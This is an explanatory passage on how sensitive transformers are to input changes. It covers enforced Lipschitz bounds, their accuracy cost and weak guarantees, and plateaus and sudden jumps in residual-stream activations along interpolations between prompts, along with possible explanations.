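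In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept dot-product attention but limited the spectral norm of every weight matrix after each training step, removed the normalization layers, and replaced each residual connection with a weighted average of a block's input and output. An ordinary residual connection adds the two, so even a block with Lipschitz constant 1 can double the network's Lipschitz bound, and 24 such blocks can raise it to about 17 million.

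A transformer with a bound below 2 did better than a published baseline on a small collection of Shakespeare's text, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on text from the internet. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
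|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required four times as much training text and a bound too large to give a useful guarantee. The matching model's small activations suggest that its true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than this bound.

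Even the bound of 10 gives little protection against a change of token. Newhouse and colleagues measured changes in a token's vector by their root-mean-square size and limited embeddings to a size of 1. Two embeddings can therefore be up to 2 apart, so the bound allows typical logit changes of up to 20, enough to overturn almost any prediction. Their robustness test used small image classifiers, not language models. A classifier with a bound of 15.2 withstood larger attacks than one with a bound of 7,618.8, and both were about 45% accurate on unperturbed images.

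In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) designed a transformer whose output changes by no more than the token being processed does, as long as the rest of the text stays fixed. They proved that such transformers can approximate any function with the same property on a bounded set of inputs, whatever the number of tokens. The constraint therefore does not limit what the transformer can approximate if the task itself has a small Lipschitz constant. Predicting text may not be such a task, because changing one word can call for a very different continuation.

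### Plateaus in activation space

A derivative can also miss a change because the model's response is nearly flat at first. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied this in the *residual stream*, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They took the last-token activations, A and B, that two prompts produce after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by points on the straight line from A to B, and measured how far the final layer's activations moved.

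For pairs of dissimilar prompts, the output of a small Qwen2 model hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. One such pair used the same sentence about a house at the end of a street, with "very" as the last word of one prompt and "in" as the last word of the other. When the prompts had similar meanings, the output changed at a roughly steady rate. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier seen flat stretches and jumps in GPT-2.

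Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models with random weights responded almost linearly. The jumps became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

To see what this does to a derivative, suppose the output along the line is

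1 / (1 + exp(−40(t − 0.5))),

where t runs from 0 at A to 1 at B. The output rises by almost exactly 1, but the slope at A is 0.00000008, so the linear estimate of the rise is 0.00000008 too. Adding the second derivative at A only increases the estimate to about 0.000002. The slope halfway along is 10, which gives an estimate ten times too large. Only gradients from many points along the line would give the right answer.

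Switching from probabilities to logits is the remedy for a saturated softmax, but it doesn't seem to help here. Janiak and colleagues measured activations before the final softmax, and the difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve.

They interpret the flat stretches as regions of similar meaning, within which the model makes similar predictions. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts supports this, but part of that contrast may arise because they divided each distance by its value at B. With this scaling, the same small, steady response looks like a slope when the total change is small and like a plateau when a large jump follows.

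Another explanation is error correction. A transformer may represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, in which case the features interfere slightly with one another and later layers need to ignore small disturbances. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes Gurnee's finding that replacing an early activation with an approximate reconstruction built from interpretable parts changed the output more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. We'd expect this if the model filters out noise, but random directions also tend to miss the sensitive ones in any high-dimensional network, even one without error correction.

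A flat response could also be a side effect of the network's components. It could come from saturated attention in the later layers, or from many internal changes that are individually unimportant or cancel out. In the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of units changed sign between two prompts while the output jumped only once. *Flat oceans* (2026) found something similar in a network that recognizes handwritten digits, where many units responding to the blank background switched on or off with little effect on the output. These explanations are compatible, and the interpolation experiments alone can't separate them because they show where the output changes but not which layer keeps it flat.
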